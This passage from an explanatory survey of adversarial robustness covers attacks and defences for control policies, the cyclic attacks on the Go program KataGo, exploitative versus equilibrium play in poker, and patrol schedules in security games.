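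The evidence is weaker than for the methods in the HalfCheetah table. The main tests used one robot and an attack that follows the gradient of the policy's value estimate, without planning ahead. In the 2021 paper, an attack of this general kind left the ordinary PPO policy with a score of 5,761, while the learned falsifier lowered it to −660. The main tests also used a different learning algorithm and a different measure of attack size, so their scores cannot be compared directly with the figures above.

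### Falsifications linked over time

Most of these models let the falsifier choose each reading afresh, so the error can jump from one extreme to the other between steps. A miscalibrated sensor drifts instead, and an attacker who wants to avoid detection may imitate it. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, study falsifications in which the error $p_t$ at step t must stay close to the previous one:

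$$\lVert p_t - p_{t-1} \rVert \le \bar\epsilon_t, \qquad \bar\epsilon_t = \bar\epsilon_{t-1} + \alpha \lVert p_{t-1} \rVert$$

α sets how quickly the limit $\bar\epsilon_t$ grows with the size of past errors, so the attack can start small and accelerate. If the error must also stay within a fixed radius, this falsifier can do no more damage than the strongest one limited only by that radius. Modeling how errors are linked over time is useful because a policy can avoid preparing for sudden jumps, and because attacks planned one step at a time miss slow, sustained deception.

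TCRL trains policies to earn reward while keeping a safety cost, such as a count of collisions, below a limit. It estimates the worst-case safety cost without training an attacker, much as WocaR estimates the worst-case return. It also constrains the rewards to be less correlated over time and to stay unpredictable, which makes it harder for an attacker to learn a pattern from them. An attacker that trains long enough against the frozen policy may still average out the noise in the rewards.

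On four tasks, Xu and colleagues report safety costs up to 190.77 times lower than existing methods under time-linked attacks, and rewards up to 1.34 times higher. A ratio as large as the first can arise when the lower cost is close to zero. The results show that reward and safety can improve together under attack, but they do not measure how much performance the defence loses when the observations are not falsified.

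## Opponents that learn to beat a fixed policy

The adversaries in the last two sections could push a robot or falsify its sensor readings. Most real opponents can do neither. A reckless driver cannot edit another car's camera image, but can swerve in front of the camera. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) asked whether an opponent with only this kind of influence can defeat a trained policy.

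Gleave and colleagues applied the fresh-adversary test to two-player contests by training an opponent against a frozen policy, which they call the victim. The opponent observes what the victim does but has no access to the victim's network. They call an opponent trained this way an adversarial policy.

### Adversarial policies in simulated contests

The victims were published policies for contests between simulated robots. In one contest, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Both had trained for at least 680 million time steps by self-play, in which each side practises against older versions of the other. The attacker was a new blocker trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many.

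The new blocker fell to the ground and never stood up, but it won 86% of the contests, compared with 47% for the ordinary blocker. It won without touching the runner, which fell over by itself. An unfamiliar opponent was not enough to make the runner fall, because blockers that lay limp or moved at random won less than 1% of the time.

To find out how the attack worked, Gleave and colleagues blinded the runner by replacing the blocker's true position with a fixed, typical one. The blind runner beat the adversary in 99% of contests but lost 78% of its contests with the ordinary blocker. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner saw, even though seeing the opponent helped the runner against the ordinary blocker.

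As in the left-right game, a designer can hedge between the two runners by randomizing. The sighted runner wins 53% of games against the ordinary blocker and 14% against the adversary, while the blind runner wins 22% against the ordinary blocker and 99% against the adversary. Choosing the blind runner at random for about a third of games wins about 43% against either blocker. But this result holds only for these two blockers, and an attacker could train a third against the mixture.

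The attack's success depends on how much of the victim's input the opponent controls. In sumo, a humanoid loses as soon as it falls, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts against two other victims, less than ordinary opponents did. It did much worse in matches between four-legged robots, where the victim sees 15 of its opponent's joint positions instead of 24. Gleave and colleagues expected this, though the two kinds of robot also differ in other ways.

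They then tried to defend the runner with further training. Training it only against the adversary cut that adversary's win rate to around 10%, but the runner lost its skill against the ordinary blocker. Training it against both kept the protection but raised the ordinary blocker's win rate by nine points, to 57%. If this adversary were the only threat, training against both would be worthwhile once the chance of meeting it passed about 10%.

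Gleave and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the defended runners, and these won at least as often as the original adversary had, so the nine-point loss gave the runners no protection against them. The new adversaries had to use a different method, lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave and colleagues took this as a sign that repeated rounds of training might eventually protect against attacks that rely on confusion.

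*Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) is more encouraging, reporting that retraining a victim against the paper's own, stronger adversaries made it substantially more resilient to adversaries from other algorithms. This is a weaker property than resisting a new attacker trained against the retrained victim, which the runner's defence failed to do.

### The attack on KataGo

The simulated robots played worse than a person would, so their weaknesses might have come from a general lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which plays far better than any human.

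In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo is a Go program that learns by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each side's chance of winning, and its search uses the network to look ahead. The number of visits measures how much it searches before each move.

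Wang and colleagues trained their adversary on games against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of against itself, and the adversary learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The attack therefore requires running the network, which anyone can do because KataGo is open source. An untrained adversary would lose every game to the full program and learn little, so it first faced early versions of KataGo. Whenever it won often enough, it moved on to a later version, and finally to the latest one, which was given more and more search.

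In the first attack, the adversary got KataGo to pass, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

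The researchers attacked the patched program again and found a weakness that was harder to fix. In the new attack, called the cyclic attack, the adversary lets KataGo surround a small group of the adversary's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring. KataGo can save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it usually estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until just before it loses the ring.

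The cyclic adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. That much search takes more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence.

The adversary loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals, so no single ranking fits all these players. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and, without a computer's help, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it nine extra stones at the start.

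Other programs share the weakness. Without retraining, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman, and people have since used cyclic attacks against several more. Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent against a copy of AlphaZero, whose training method KataGo follows. The opponent won 90% of games when the copy did not search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits.

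### Training on known losing positions

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original adversary in 94.1% of 2,000 games even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

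Tseng and colleagues tested later versions. The retrained attacker's 92% win rate, mentioned earlier, was given without a search setting, and results depend heavily on search. Against the December 2023 network, one retrained cyclic attacker won 65% of games at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

They found another weakness in that network. An attacker that started from an early, non-cyclic version of the adversary learned to make KataGo needlessly give away two stones. This revived an effectively dead group of the attacker's stones, because a rule against repeating positions stopped KataGo from recapturing. The "gift" attack won 91% of games at 512 visits but won less often with more search.

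In February 2024 Wu added positions from both attacks to KataGo's training. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits from 91% to zero. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older cyclic attacker against the May network, using 293 V100 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the 41,511 GPU-days used to train the network. The new attacker steered KataGo into larger, oblong rings and won 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

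### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Wu's defence made up a tiny part of KataGo's training, so Tseng and colleagues also built a defender that put more weight on robustness. Starting from the 2022 KataGo, they trained a defender against the latest attacker, then an attacker against the new defender, and repeated this nine times. The defender played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself to keep its general skill.

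With enough search, each defender in the sequence beat the attacker it had trained against, usually in more than 95% of games, and earlier attackers too. So the process did not cycle, unlike the designer who keeps switching between A and B in the left-right game. But *Beyond the Board* (2024), a summary by the research group FAR.AI, reports that the protection did not carry over to unseen attackers. After the ninth defence, a ninth round of attack training produced an opponent that won 42% of games at 65,536 visits.

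Some attackers during training were weak, and the defenders that faced them may have learned little. *Keep on Going* (2025), which trains humanoid robots against an adversary, describes the same problem. An attacker in a zero-sum game does not necessarily keep improving, and when it stops, the defender overfits to a weak attacker.

Tseng and colleagues also trained two attackers without using any of the intermediate defenders. One leaves many of its own stones in atari (open to capture) while KataGo builds a ring. The other passes for its first several moves. The first attacker won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and the second won 91% at 512 visits and 5% at 4,096.

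The table lists the main results. The last column is the total computing power used to produce the attacker, including the earlier attackers it started from, divided by the total used to produce the defender. A dash means the win rate is not among the main reported results.

| Defender | Attacker | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
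| KataGo 2022, undefended | Original cyclic | – | 97% | – | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 47% | – | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Atari | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
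| After nine rounds | Passing | 91% | 5% | – | 9% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

Wang and colleagues put the original attacker's share at 14%, and the 10% in the table is Tseng and colleagues' later estimate.

The defender may still have been vulnerable at 4,096 visits, despite the low win rates. Training progress is hard to predict, and the original cyclic adversary improved little for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. The ninth attacker had trained only against defenders with up to 512 visits but still won often at 65,536 visits.

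### A different network

Every network in KataGo's main line is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods. One possible explanation for the cyclic weakness was that such a network evaluates a group's safety by a local rule that fails for large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With heavy search, it played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professionals.

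The transformer lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had not been trained against it, and 78% at 65,536 visits to a retrained version. These losses show that convolution is not the cause of the vulnerability. They do not show that an attack takes little compute, because training the attacker took nearly five times as much as training the transformer, though most of that had gone into the earlier attack on KataGo. Tseng and colleagues also cite another team's hybrid network, which was more robust than a comparable convolutional one but still vulnerable.

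### The cost of attacking and defending

In the nine rounds, training the defenders took 282 GPU-days and training the attackers took 5,114, about 18 times as much. The most compute-intensive defence took 85 GPU-days, while the least compute-intensive attack took 238. Defending against a known attack therefore takes far less compute than finding the attack in the first place.

The ninth attacker nevertheless used only 26% of the defender's total compute of 28,296 GPU-days, which includes 21,681 for the original KataGo and about 6,300 for the attackers that the defenders trained against. The 18-fold ratio is useful to a designer who wants to compare the compute needed to find attacks with the compute needed to answer them, while the 26% is useful for estimating how much compute an outsider, who needs only one attack that works, would use to beat the finished program.

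The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks. The original adversary took 2,223 GPU-days to reach a 97% win rate at 4,096 visits. Against the defender from the nine rounds, an attacker with a similar budget reached 5%, and the ninth attacker needed 7,337 GPU-days to reach 59%. The defence helped much less when the defender used little search. The atari attacker won over 60% of games at 256 visits after about 500 GPU-days, less compute than the original adversary had needed to learn to beat undefended KataGo.

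People can carry out some attacks without a computer once they have studied them. The Go expert on Tseng and colleagues' team used the large-ring attack to beat the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits on his third attempt. A version of the attack with a more intricate ring took him more than 20 attempts at 512 visits, and he could not make the gift attack work at 256 visits or more.

### Lost playing strength

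Becoming more robust made the defender somewhat weaker in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues compared the programs on the Elo scale, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of games. At 4,096 visits, the defender from the nine rounds was 107 points weaker than the original KataGo and lost 66% of the games between them. Its estimated rating of 5,017 was still over 1,100 points above the highest rating any human had reached.

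How much this matters depends on the ordinary opponent. Against the undefended KataGo, an identical program wins half its games and the defended one wins 34%, so the defence lowers the win rate by 16 percentage points. Against an attacker trained specifically on it, the undefended program wins about 3% of games and the defended one about 41%, a gain of 38 points. By the formula C / (C + L), with C = 16 and L = 38, the defence is worthwhile when the chance of meeting such an attacker is above about 30%. If the ordinary opponents are human, both programs win almost every game, so the defence lowers the win rate very little and is worthwhile at almost any chance of an attack.

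The share of self-play games controls this price. In preliminary tests, Tseng and colleagues tried ten mixtures of self-play and attack data. With 80% self-play or less, the program often became much weaker at ordinary Go, and with 95% or more it learned to resist the adversary slowly. They settled on a mixture in which about 90% of the training data came from self-play. (Perfect play in Go would be both the strongest and the most robust, so the trade-off comes from imperfect learning and not from the game.)

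### Why the weakness persists

Self-play is the main suspected cause of the weakness. In theory, an idealized version of self-play converges to an equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can exploit, so KataGo's training already aims at a worst-case optimum. But a program that only plays opponents of its own strength and style may never see certain mistakes punished. Neither copy of KataGo tries to lure the other into building a ring, so neither learns that rings are dangerous. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and KataGo all train by self-play, and all have the weakness. The transformer became vulnerable to the cyclic attack early in training and did not become less vulnerable as it grew stronger.

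The defended programs had practised directly against cyclic attacks, so self-play does not explain why they kept losing. The problem is poor generalization. To a human, the attackers in the nine rounds differ only in details such as the size and position of the group inside the ring, and capturing that group in time beats them all. The networks seem to have learned each variant separately. In one position on an 11-by-11 board, Tseng and colleagues' transformer gave White an 80% chance of winning at 512 visits, although Black was winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, the estimate correctly fell to 1.7%.

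Limited search may also play a part. In an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, one reader suggested that the gift and atari attacks delay the damage until it is too far ahead for the network and search to foresee. KataGo's developer replied that the atari attack was still a cyclic attack, as was the one on the transformer. The suggestion fits the gift attack better, since that attack stops working once the search looks a few moves further. The original cyclic attack won most games even at 10 million visits, so limited search explains it poorly.

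### Remedies that nobody had tested on these attacks

Defending a Go program against any fixed attack takes little compute, so Tseng and colleagues suggest that training on a large enough collection of attacks might protect it completely. On boards smaller than 11 by 11, where strong programs already play close to perfectly, none of their attackers won with its characteristic trick, which hints that such protection is possible. Real tasks are rarely that small, so the obstacle is the compute needed to find enough varied attacks.

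Faster searches could reduce the computation this takes. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) presents MADRID, which looks for game situations that make a team of trained agents fail. It doesn't require gradients or training an opponent, and it works regardless of how the agents are built. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) attacks programs that learned chess from sequences of moves. At each turn, one of its attackers plays the legal move that makes the program give the highest probability to an illegal reply. Another picks the move that causes the largest error in a separate predictor, which estimates the board from the program's internal state.

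These methods find failures without a long training run, but they do not replace a trained opponent. Like the simple sensor attacks on robots, the chess attackers may miss traps that take many moves to set, because they look only one move ahead.

Tseng and colleagues also propose replacing plain self-play. One option is to keep a population of strategies. Policy-space response oracles, for instance, repeatedly train a best response to a mixture of the strategies found so far and add it to the population. A Go program trained this way might find the cyclic attack on its own and learn to defend against it. The nine rounds were a narrow version of this idea, with a single line of attackers that all used rings. A broader population would need more compute.

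Another option is to train with a method designed to approach an equilibrium. DeepNash used such a method to learn the board game Stratego, which has vastly more possible games than Go, and related methods have beaten professional poker players. But a neural network only approximates an equilibrium and could still evaluate positions incorrectly when they are unlike those it trained on, which is how the defended Go programs failed.

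The third proposal is to let the defender keep learning during use. All the attacks in this section were trained against a frozen copy of the defender, and a defender that changed after its first losses would no longer match that copy. The 18-fold difference in training would then favor the defender, since answering a new attack takes far less training than finding one. The defender would still lose the first games, which may be acceptable in Go but not in driving. Gleave and colleagues point out that developers of safety-critical systems normally test a model and then freeze it, so that later training cannot introduce new faults. A defender that keeps learning loses that protection, and an attacker could try to influence what it learns.

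## Cautious and exploitative play in poker and security patrols

The Go defences were designed only to make a program hard to beat. In many contests a player also wants to win as much as possible from opponents who make mistakes, and the two aims conflict. Equilibrium play limits losses against any opponent but wins little from a weak one. Play tuned to one opponent's habits wins more from that opponent but creates weaknesses that others can exploit.

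### Rock-paper-scissors

Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a loss scores −1, and the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The equilibrium policy plays each move a third of the time and averages 0 against every opponent. Always playing paper averages 1/2 − 1/4 = 0.25 a round, but an opponent who switches to scissors then wins every round. Playing rock 1/3 of the time and paper 2/3 averages 1/6 a round, two thirds of the gain from always playing paper, and its worst-case average loss is 1/3 a round instead of 1.

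To see why, write a, b and c for the probabilities of playing rock, paper and scissors, and ε for the exploitability the player accepts. An opponent who always plays paper wins a − c on average, and one who always plays scissors wins b − a. If neither exceeds ε, then b − c is at most 2ε. The player's gain against the rock-heavy opponent is (b − c)/4, so

$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

The player reaches this limit by moving probability ε from scissors to paper. At ε = 1/3, scissors has no probability left, so the player has to take any more from rock. Each further unit of exposure then adds only 1/8 to the gain, a quarter of what it added before.

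### Restricted Nash responses

*Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) applies this trade-off to a player who has a model of the opponent but does not fully trust it. The method changes the game so that, before each hand, a hidden coin toss forces the opponent to follow the model with probability p and otherwise lets the opponent play anything. The player's equilibrium policy in the changed game is called a restricted Nash response. At p = 0 it is ordinary equilibrium play, and at p = 1 it is a best response to the model.

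In rock-paper-scissors, the player maximizes p × gain − (1 − p) × ε, where p is the player's trust in the model. The even mixture is best when p is below 2/3, the mixture of rock and paper between 2/3 and 8/9, and always playing paper above 8/9. These thresholds are break-even probabilities like those in the left-right game, but there the probability was the chance that the opponent adapts.

Each restricted Nash response earns as much against the model as any policy that is no more exploitable. If a second policy were no more exploitable and earned more against the model, it would do at least as well against the free opponent and therefore better in the changed game, but the first policy is already a best response there. An earlier method by Peter McCracken and Michael Bowling searched for such policies directly, but it took too much computation for games much larger than rock-paper-scissors.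 Computing a restricted Nash response for poker took less than a day on one processor.

Johanson and colleagues tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bets have a fixed size and each player combines two private cards with five shared ones. Results below are in thousandths of a small bet per hand (mb/h), and a player who always folds loses 750 mb/h. The full game has about 10¹⁸ states, so they grouped similar hands into a simpler game with 6.45 billion states. To model a program, they typically recorded 5 million hands of it playing against an opponent who called or raised at random, and counted how often the program chose each action.

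They then varied p and plotted the gain against two of the models as exploitability rose. Both curves climb steeply and then flatten, as in rock-paper-scissors. The plots extend past 8,000 mb/h, and giving up a little gain at the far end removes much of the exploitability.

For a tournament in the full game, they set p so that each response was exploitable by about 100 mb/h. The table compares three ways to play against seven programs. "Others" is the average result against the remaining six programs and the equilibrium program.

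| Modeled program | Equilibrium program | Best response, modeled program | Best response, others | Restricted response, modeled program | Restricted response, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 |
| PsOpti6 | 123 | 330 | −63 | 234 | 32 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 |
| S1239 | 70 | 106 | −11 | 111 | 52 |
| S1399 | 68 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 |
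| S2298 | 17 | 33 | −2 | 31 | 57 |

The best responses won heavily against the programs they were built to exploit and lost on average to the rest. A60 is so weak that the best response to it won 2,170 mb/h, yet the best responses to the other six programs all lost to A60. The restricted responses kept between a quarter and nearly all of the best responses' winnings and still won on average against the other programs.

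However, each restricted response averaged less against the same "others" than the equilibrium program, which averaged between 46 and 62 mb/h. The restricted response to A80 won 252 mb/h more than the equilibrium program against A80 and about 47 mb/h less against the rest, so it is the better choice if the chance of meeting A80 is above about 16%.

Johanson and colleagues also built an adaptive player that chose among four of these responses during a match according to how well each was doing, much as PROTECTED chooses among policies for robots. In matches of 1,000 hands, it beat two programs that played no part in its design, Bluffbot and Monash, by more than the equilibrium program did. The same player built from best responses did poorly against both. (A model built from a few hundred hands deserves less trust than one built from millions, and Johanson and Bowling, in *Data Biased Robust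 Counter Strategies*, take up the problem of incomplete information about an opponent.)

### The exploitability of poker programs

The "equilibrium program" plays only an approximate equilibrium, which its designers computed for a simplified game. The simplification is much cruder in no-limit hold'em, where a player can bet any number of chips. The version played in the Annual Computer Poker Competition has over 10¹⁶⁰ decision points. The strongest programs of 2016 grouped similar hands, allowed only a few bet sizes, computed an approximate equilibrium of this smaller game and translated real bets into the nearest allowed ones.

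Slumbot and Act1 looked evenly matched in the 2016 competition. Slumbot finished second, losing to the winner by about 12 thousandths of a big blind per hand (mBB/h), and Act1 finished third, with average losses of about 17 mBB/h. Lisý and Bowling (2016), in *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots*, then measured how much an opponent with access to the programs' strategies could win from them.

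Their attacker, local best response, does not need training. It starts with equal probabilities for every pair of cards the program might hold, and after each of the program's actions it updates them by Bayes' rule. It then compares possible bets on the assumption that nobody will bet again. If the pot is M, a bet of size b is worth

$$fM + (1-f)\left[w(M+b) - (1-w)b\right]$$

where f is the chance that the program folds and w is the attacker's chance of winning if it does not. With a pot of 10, a bet of 10, f = 0.4 and w = 0.5, the bet is worth 7. If the attacker's overall chance of winning is 60%, checking is worth only 6, so the attacker bets.

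Slumbot lost 3,763 mBB/h to this attacker and Act1 lost 3,302, each more than four times what a player loses by always folding. Two older programs from the University of Alberta lost even more. As with a trained adversary, a true best response would win at least as much. Lisý and Bowling could not test the winning program in time but expected it to be highly exploitable as well. Act1 was less exploitable than Slumbot, even though it had lost to Slumbot.

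The attacker won far more from Slumbot when it only checked or called in the first two rounds. When it could bet from the first round, it won only 763 mBB/h, because it bet too early and made Slumbot fold. Most of the losses came from grouping hands together. A program that distinguished every hand but considered only four actions was exploitable by just 90 mBB/h if the opponent used the same four, but it lost 2,403 mBB/h against other bet sizes.

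These figures are for an attacker who can look up the program's probabilities for every hand. An ordinary competitor would have to infer them from play, which the tournament entrants were not trying to do. As with the Go programs, a good record against strong opponents is weak evidence of how a program would do in the worst case.

### Exact measurements of learned policies

Lisý and Bowling could give only a lower bound on exploitability. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, computed it exactly for learned policies in five smaller games. One was a form of Liar's Dice, and the others were versions of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has 6 to 27 million situations that a player can tell apart, and computing the best response takes about 30 to 90 seconds.

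Simple self-play can fail badly in such games. A learner that keeps best-responding to its own last policy can cycle, like the designer who switches between A and B in the left-right game, and in rock-paper-scissors it is as exploitable as possible at every step. Researchers had therefore developed algorithms that add game-theoretic methods, such as PSRO, the neural network form of the policy-space response oracles proposed for Go, and R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash.

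Rudolph and colleagues compared four of these algorithms with three general-purpose learning methods, including PPO. The general-purpose methods trained in self-play with a large bonus for random play. Each update aims to increase the expected reward plus this bonus, while limiting how much the policy changes. In rock-paper-scissors, the bonus pulls the learner toward playing each move equally often, which is the equilibrium.

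The study tested 50 settings of each algorithm in each game, with three random seeds per setting, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds each, for a total of 7,000 training runs. None of the four specialized algorithms did better than the general methods. ESCHER was far behind in every game and PSRO in most, while R-NaD and NFSP sometimes came close. The general methods also drew with or beat the specialized algorithms in direct matches.

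Rudolph and colleagues had predicted the result and tuned the rival algorithms themselves, so the comparison was not neutral, and they published all their runs for this reason. They also used only one version of each specialized algorithm and stopped at 10 million steps, when preliminary tests suggested that every method was still improving. The result is nevertheless relevant to the remedies proposed for Go, because an algorithm with better theoretical guarantees may not produce a less exploitable policy when training is limited.

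### Patrol schedules against human attackers

Airport police and park rangers face a similar choice between guarding against anyone and exploiting a model of how people behave. In a security game, the defender has too few guards for all the targets and commits to a probability of covering each one. The attacker studies the schedule and picks a target. An attacker who picks a target with coverage x expects

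$$x \times \text{penalty} + (1 - x) \times \text{reward}$$

Early scheduling programs assumed an attacker who always picks the target with the highest expected payoff. Suppose one guard covers gate 1 with probability x and gate 2 otherwise. An attacker gains 4 at an unguarded gate and loses 4 at a guarded one. The defender gains 1 for a capture, loses 1 if an attack on gate 1 succeeds, and loses 9 if an attack on gate 2 succeeds. The attacker prefers gate 1 when x is below 50%, so the standard schedule sets x at 50% or slightly below. If the attacker then makes a tiny mistake and picks gate 2, the defender loses 4 on average.

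Pita and colleagues (2012), in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a schedule called MATCH. If the attacker picks a target that is worse for the attacker than the best one available, MATCH limits the defender's resulting loss to β times the attacker's. A very large β gives the standard schedule, and β = 0 gives the same guarantee as the maximin schedule, which ignores the attacker's interests.

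| Schedule | Chance that gate 1 is guarded | Defender's payoff, attack on gate 1 | Defender's payoff, attack on gate 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 50% | 0 | −4 |
| MATCH, β = 1 | 36% | −0.29 | −2.57 |
| Maximin | 17% | −0.67 | −0.67 |

Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR, then the leading schedule built on a model of human choice. BRQR assumes that people choose better targets more often, with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda U}$, where U is the target's expected payoff and λ is fitted to past choices. The attackers were 363 online workers, who played 8,823 games. They saw the rewards, the penalties and the schedule for eight gates with three guards, and earned more money if they chose well.

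In 100 new sets of payoffs, with β fixed at 1, MATCH did significantly better in 42, BRQR did significantly better in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. In 83 of the 100, people's choices did not fit BRQR's predictions. Pita and colleagues then refitted λ separately for 15 of the sets where MATCH had done better, and 41 more people played against both schedules. MATCH did significantly better in 8 of these, and the other 7 showed no significant difference. Refitting on data from the same 15 games gave BRQR an advantage, but choosing only games it had lost put it at a disadvantage.

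### A better model of the attacker

The failure might lie in that particular model and not in modeling as such. Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, kept the idea that people choose at random but favor better targets, and replaced the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

$$-9.85 \times \text{coverage} + 0.37 \times \text{reward} + 0.15 \times \text{penalty}$$

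The weights came from fitting the model to the choices of 33 people in ten games. With these weights, adding ten percentage points of coverage deters an attacker as much as lowering the reward by 2.7 points. The formula doesn't calculate expected payoff correctly, because it adds coverage to the reward instead of multiplying them. But its predictions fitted the choices in 51 of the 100 earlier payoff sets, compared with 8 for the old model.

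A schedule built on the new model reversed the earlier result. In experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, 547 people played 11,102 games. The table shows how many payoff sets each schedule won by a statistically significant margin.

| Attackers and game | Model-based schedule better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 targets, old model (Pita and colleagues) | 6 | 52 | 42 |
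| Online workers, 8 targets, new model | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Security experts, 8 targets, new model | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, weights from 8 targets | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The security experts were 27 current and former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. They chose more rationally than the online workers, and the model-based schedule's advantage over MATCH shrank. They were still far from perfectly rational, since the model-based schedule did better than the standard one in all 22 payoff sets. With 24 targets, the model's original weights were less accurate, and refitting them to 388 new choices restored most of the advantage.

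Nguyen and colleagues also gave MATCH the new model and used that model to choose β. The model-based schedule won 5 payoff sets against this improved version and lost 3, so most of the benefit came from predicting people well and less from the choice of optimization method.

All these attackers knew the schedule, but few of them computed a best response. People who see the same schedule tend to make the same kinds of mistake. As long as those mistakes don't change, a defender who can predict them does better by averaging over them than by guarding against every possible choice.

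### Attackers who learn between rounds

Poachers and illegal fishermen return many times, so both they and the defender can learn from earlier attacks. Kar, Fang and colleagues (2015) studied this in *A Game of Thrones*, using an online game in which people placed snares in a park of 25 cells protected by 9 rangers. A new group played five rounds against each defence over about two weeks, and an average of 38 people per group completed all five. The first round always used the maximin schedule because there was no data yet. After each round, the researchers refitted the model to all the attacks so far and computed a new schedule.

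Most people in the first round chose cells with low to medium coverage, but fitting Nguyen and colleagues' formula to their choices gave a positive weight on coverage, as if poachers were attracted to rangers. The formula could not capture the actual pattern because it assumes that people judge probabilities accurately. A defender who relied on the fitted weight would send the rangers to the same cells every time and leave the rest unprotected. Kar and colleagues therefore changed the model so that high probabilities count as higher than they are and low ones as lower, which fitted the choices better.

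Even so, every schedule based on existing models did significantly worse than maximin in the second round. In one park layout the defender scored −5.26 with the extended formula and −0.18 with maximin. Attackers had seen only a few levels of coverage in the first round, so the fitted models had to extrapolate to the rest, and more attacks on the same schedule would not have helped.

In one layout, the extended formula beat maximin in rounds three, four and five, but it took all five rounds to make up for its early loss. A version that fitted separate weights to each attack, the basis of a wildlife protection program called PAWS, did worst over all rounds in both layouts where Kar and colleagues compared the models.

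The attackers also adapted. Of those who had succeeded in one round, 75% chose a similar cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. Kar and colleagues' own model, SHARP, makes a type of cell more attractive after successful attacks and less attractive after failures. It estimates the appeal of untested cells from the most similar tested ones. It also discounts early evidence by giving these adjustments a weight of 1/4 after the first round, 1/3 after the second, 1/2 after the third and full weight after the fourth.

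SHARP did better than every other schedule in all the later rounds on four layouts, including two with animals scattered at random. In the second round on the layout above, it scored −0.10, only slightly better than maximin, and mainly avoided the losses of the other fitted models. Its rule also relies on attackers repeating what worked, and nobody in the experiment knew the rule or tried to mislead it.

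Early losses can matter more in a park than in an online game. A round of patrols may last weeks or months, and better schedules later cannot bring back animals killed while the defender is still learning.

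## Why robustness costs ordinary performance and how to lower the cost

In the examples so far, the drop in ordinary performance caused by robustness has ranged from 0.24% for a framework of bars to nearly half of the nominal payoff in the left-right game. Such a drop can have three causes. The best policy for ordinary conditions may differ from the best policy for the worst case, and then no designer can avoid the drop. The learner may have too little data, or too small a model, to do well in both. The training method may also optimize badly or protect against too much.

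Researchers have studied these causes most closely in image classification, where an adversary alters each image slightly to make a classifier misread it. Adversarial training chooses the classifier's settings θ to solve

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}\left[ \max_{|\delta_i| \le \epsilon} \ell(\theta, x + \delta, y) \right]$$

where x is an image, y is its correct label, ℓ is the loss and $\delta_i$ is the change to pixel value i. The limit ε is often 8/255 of the full range of brightness. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images that the classifier gets right, and attacked accuracy is the share it still gets right after the adversary has altered them.

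### Features that predict well but break easily

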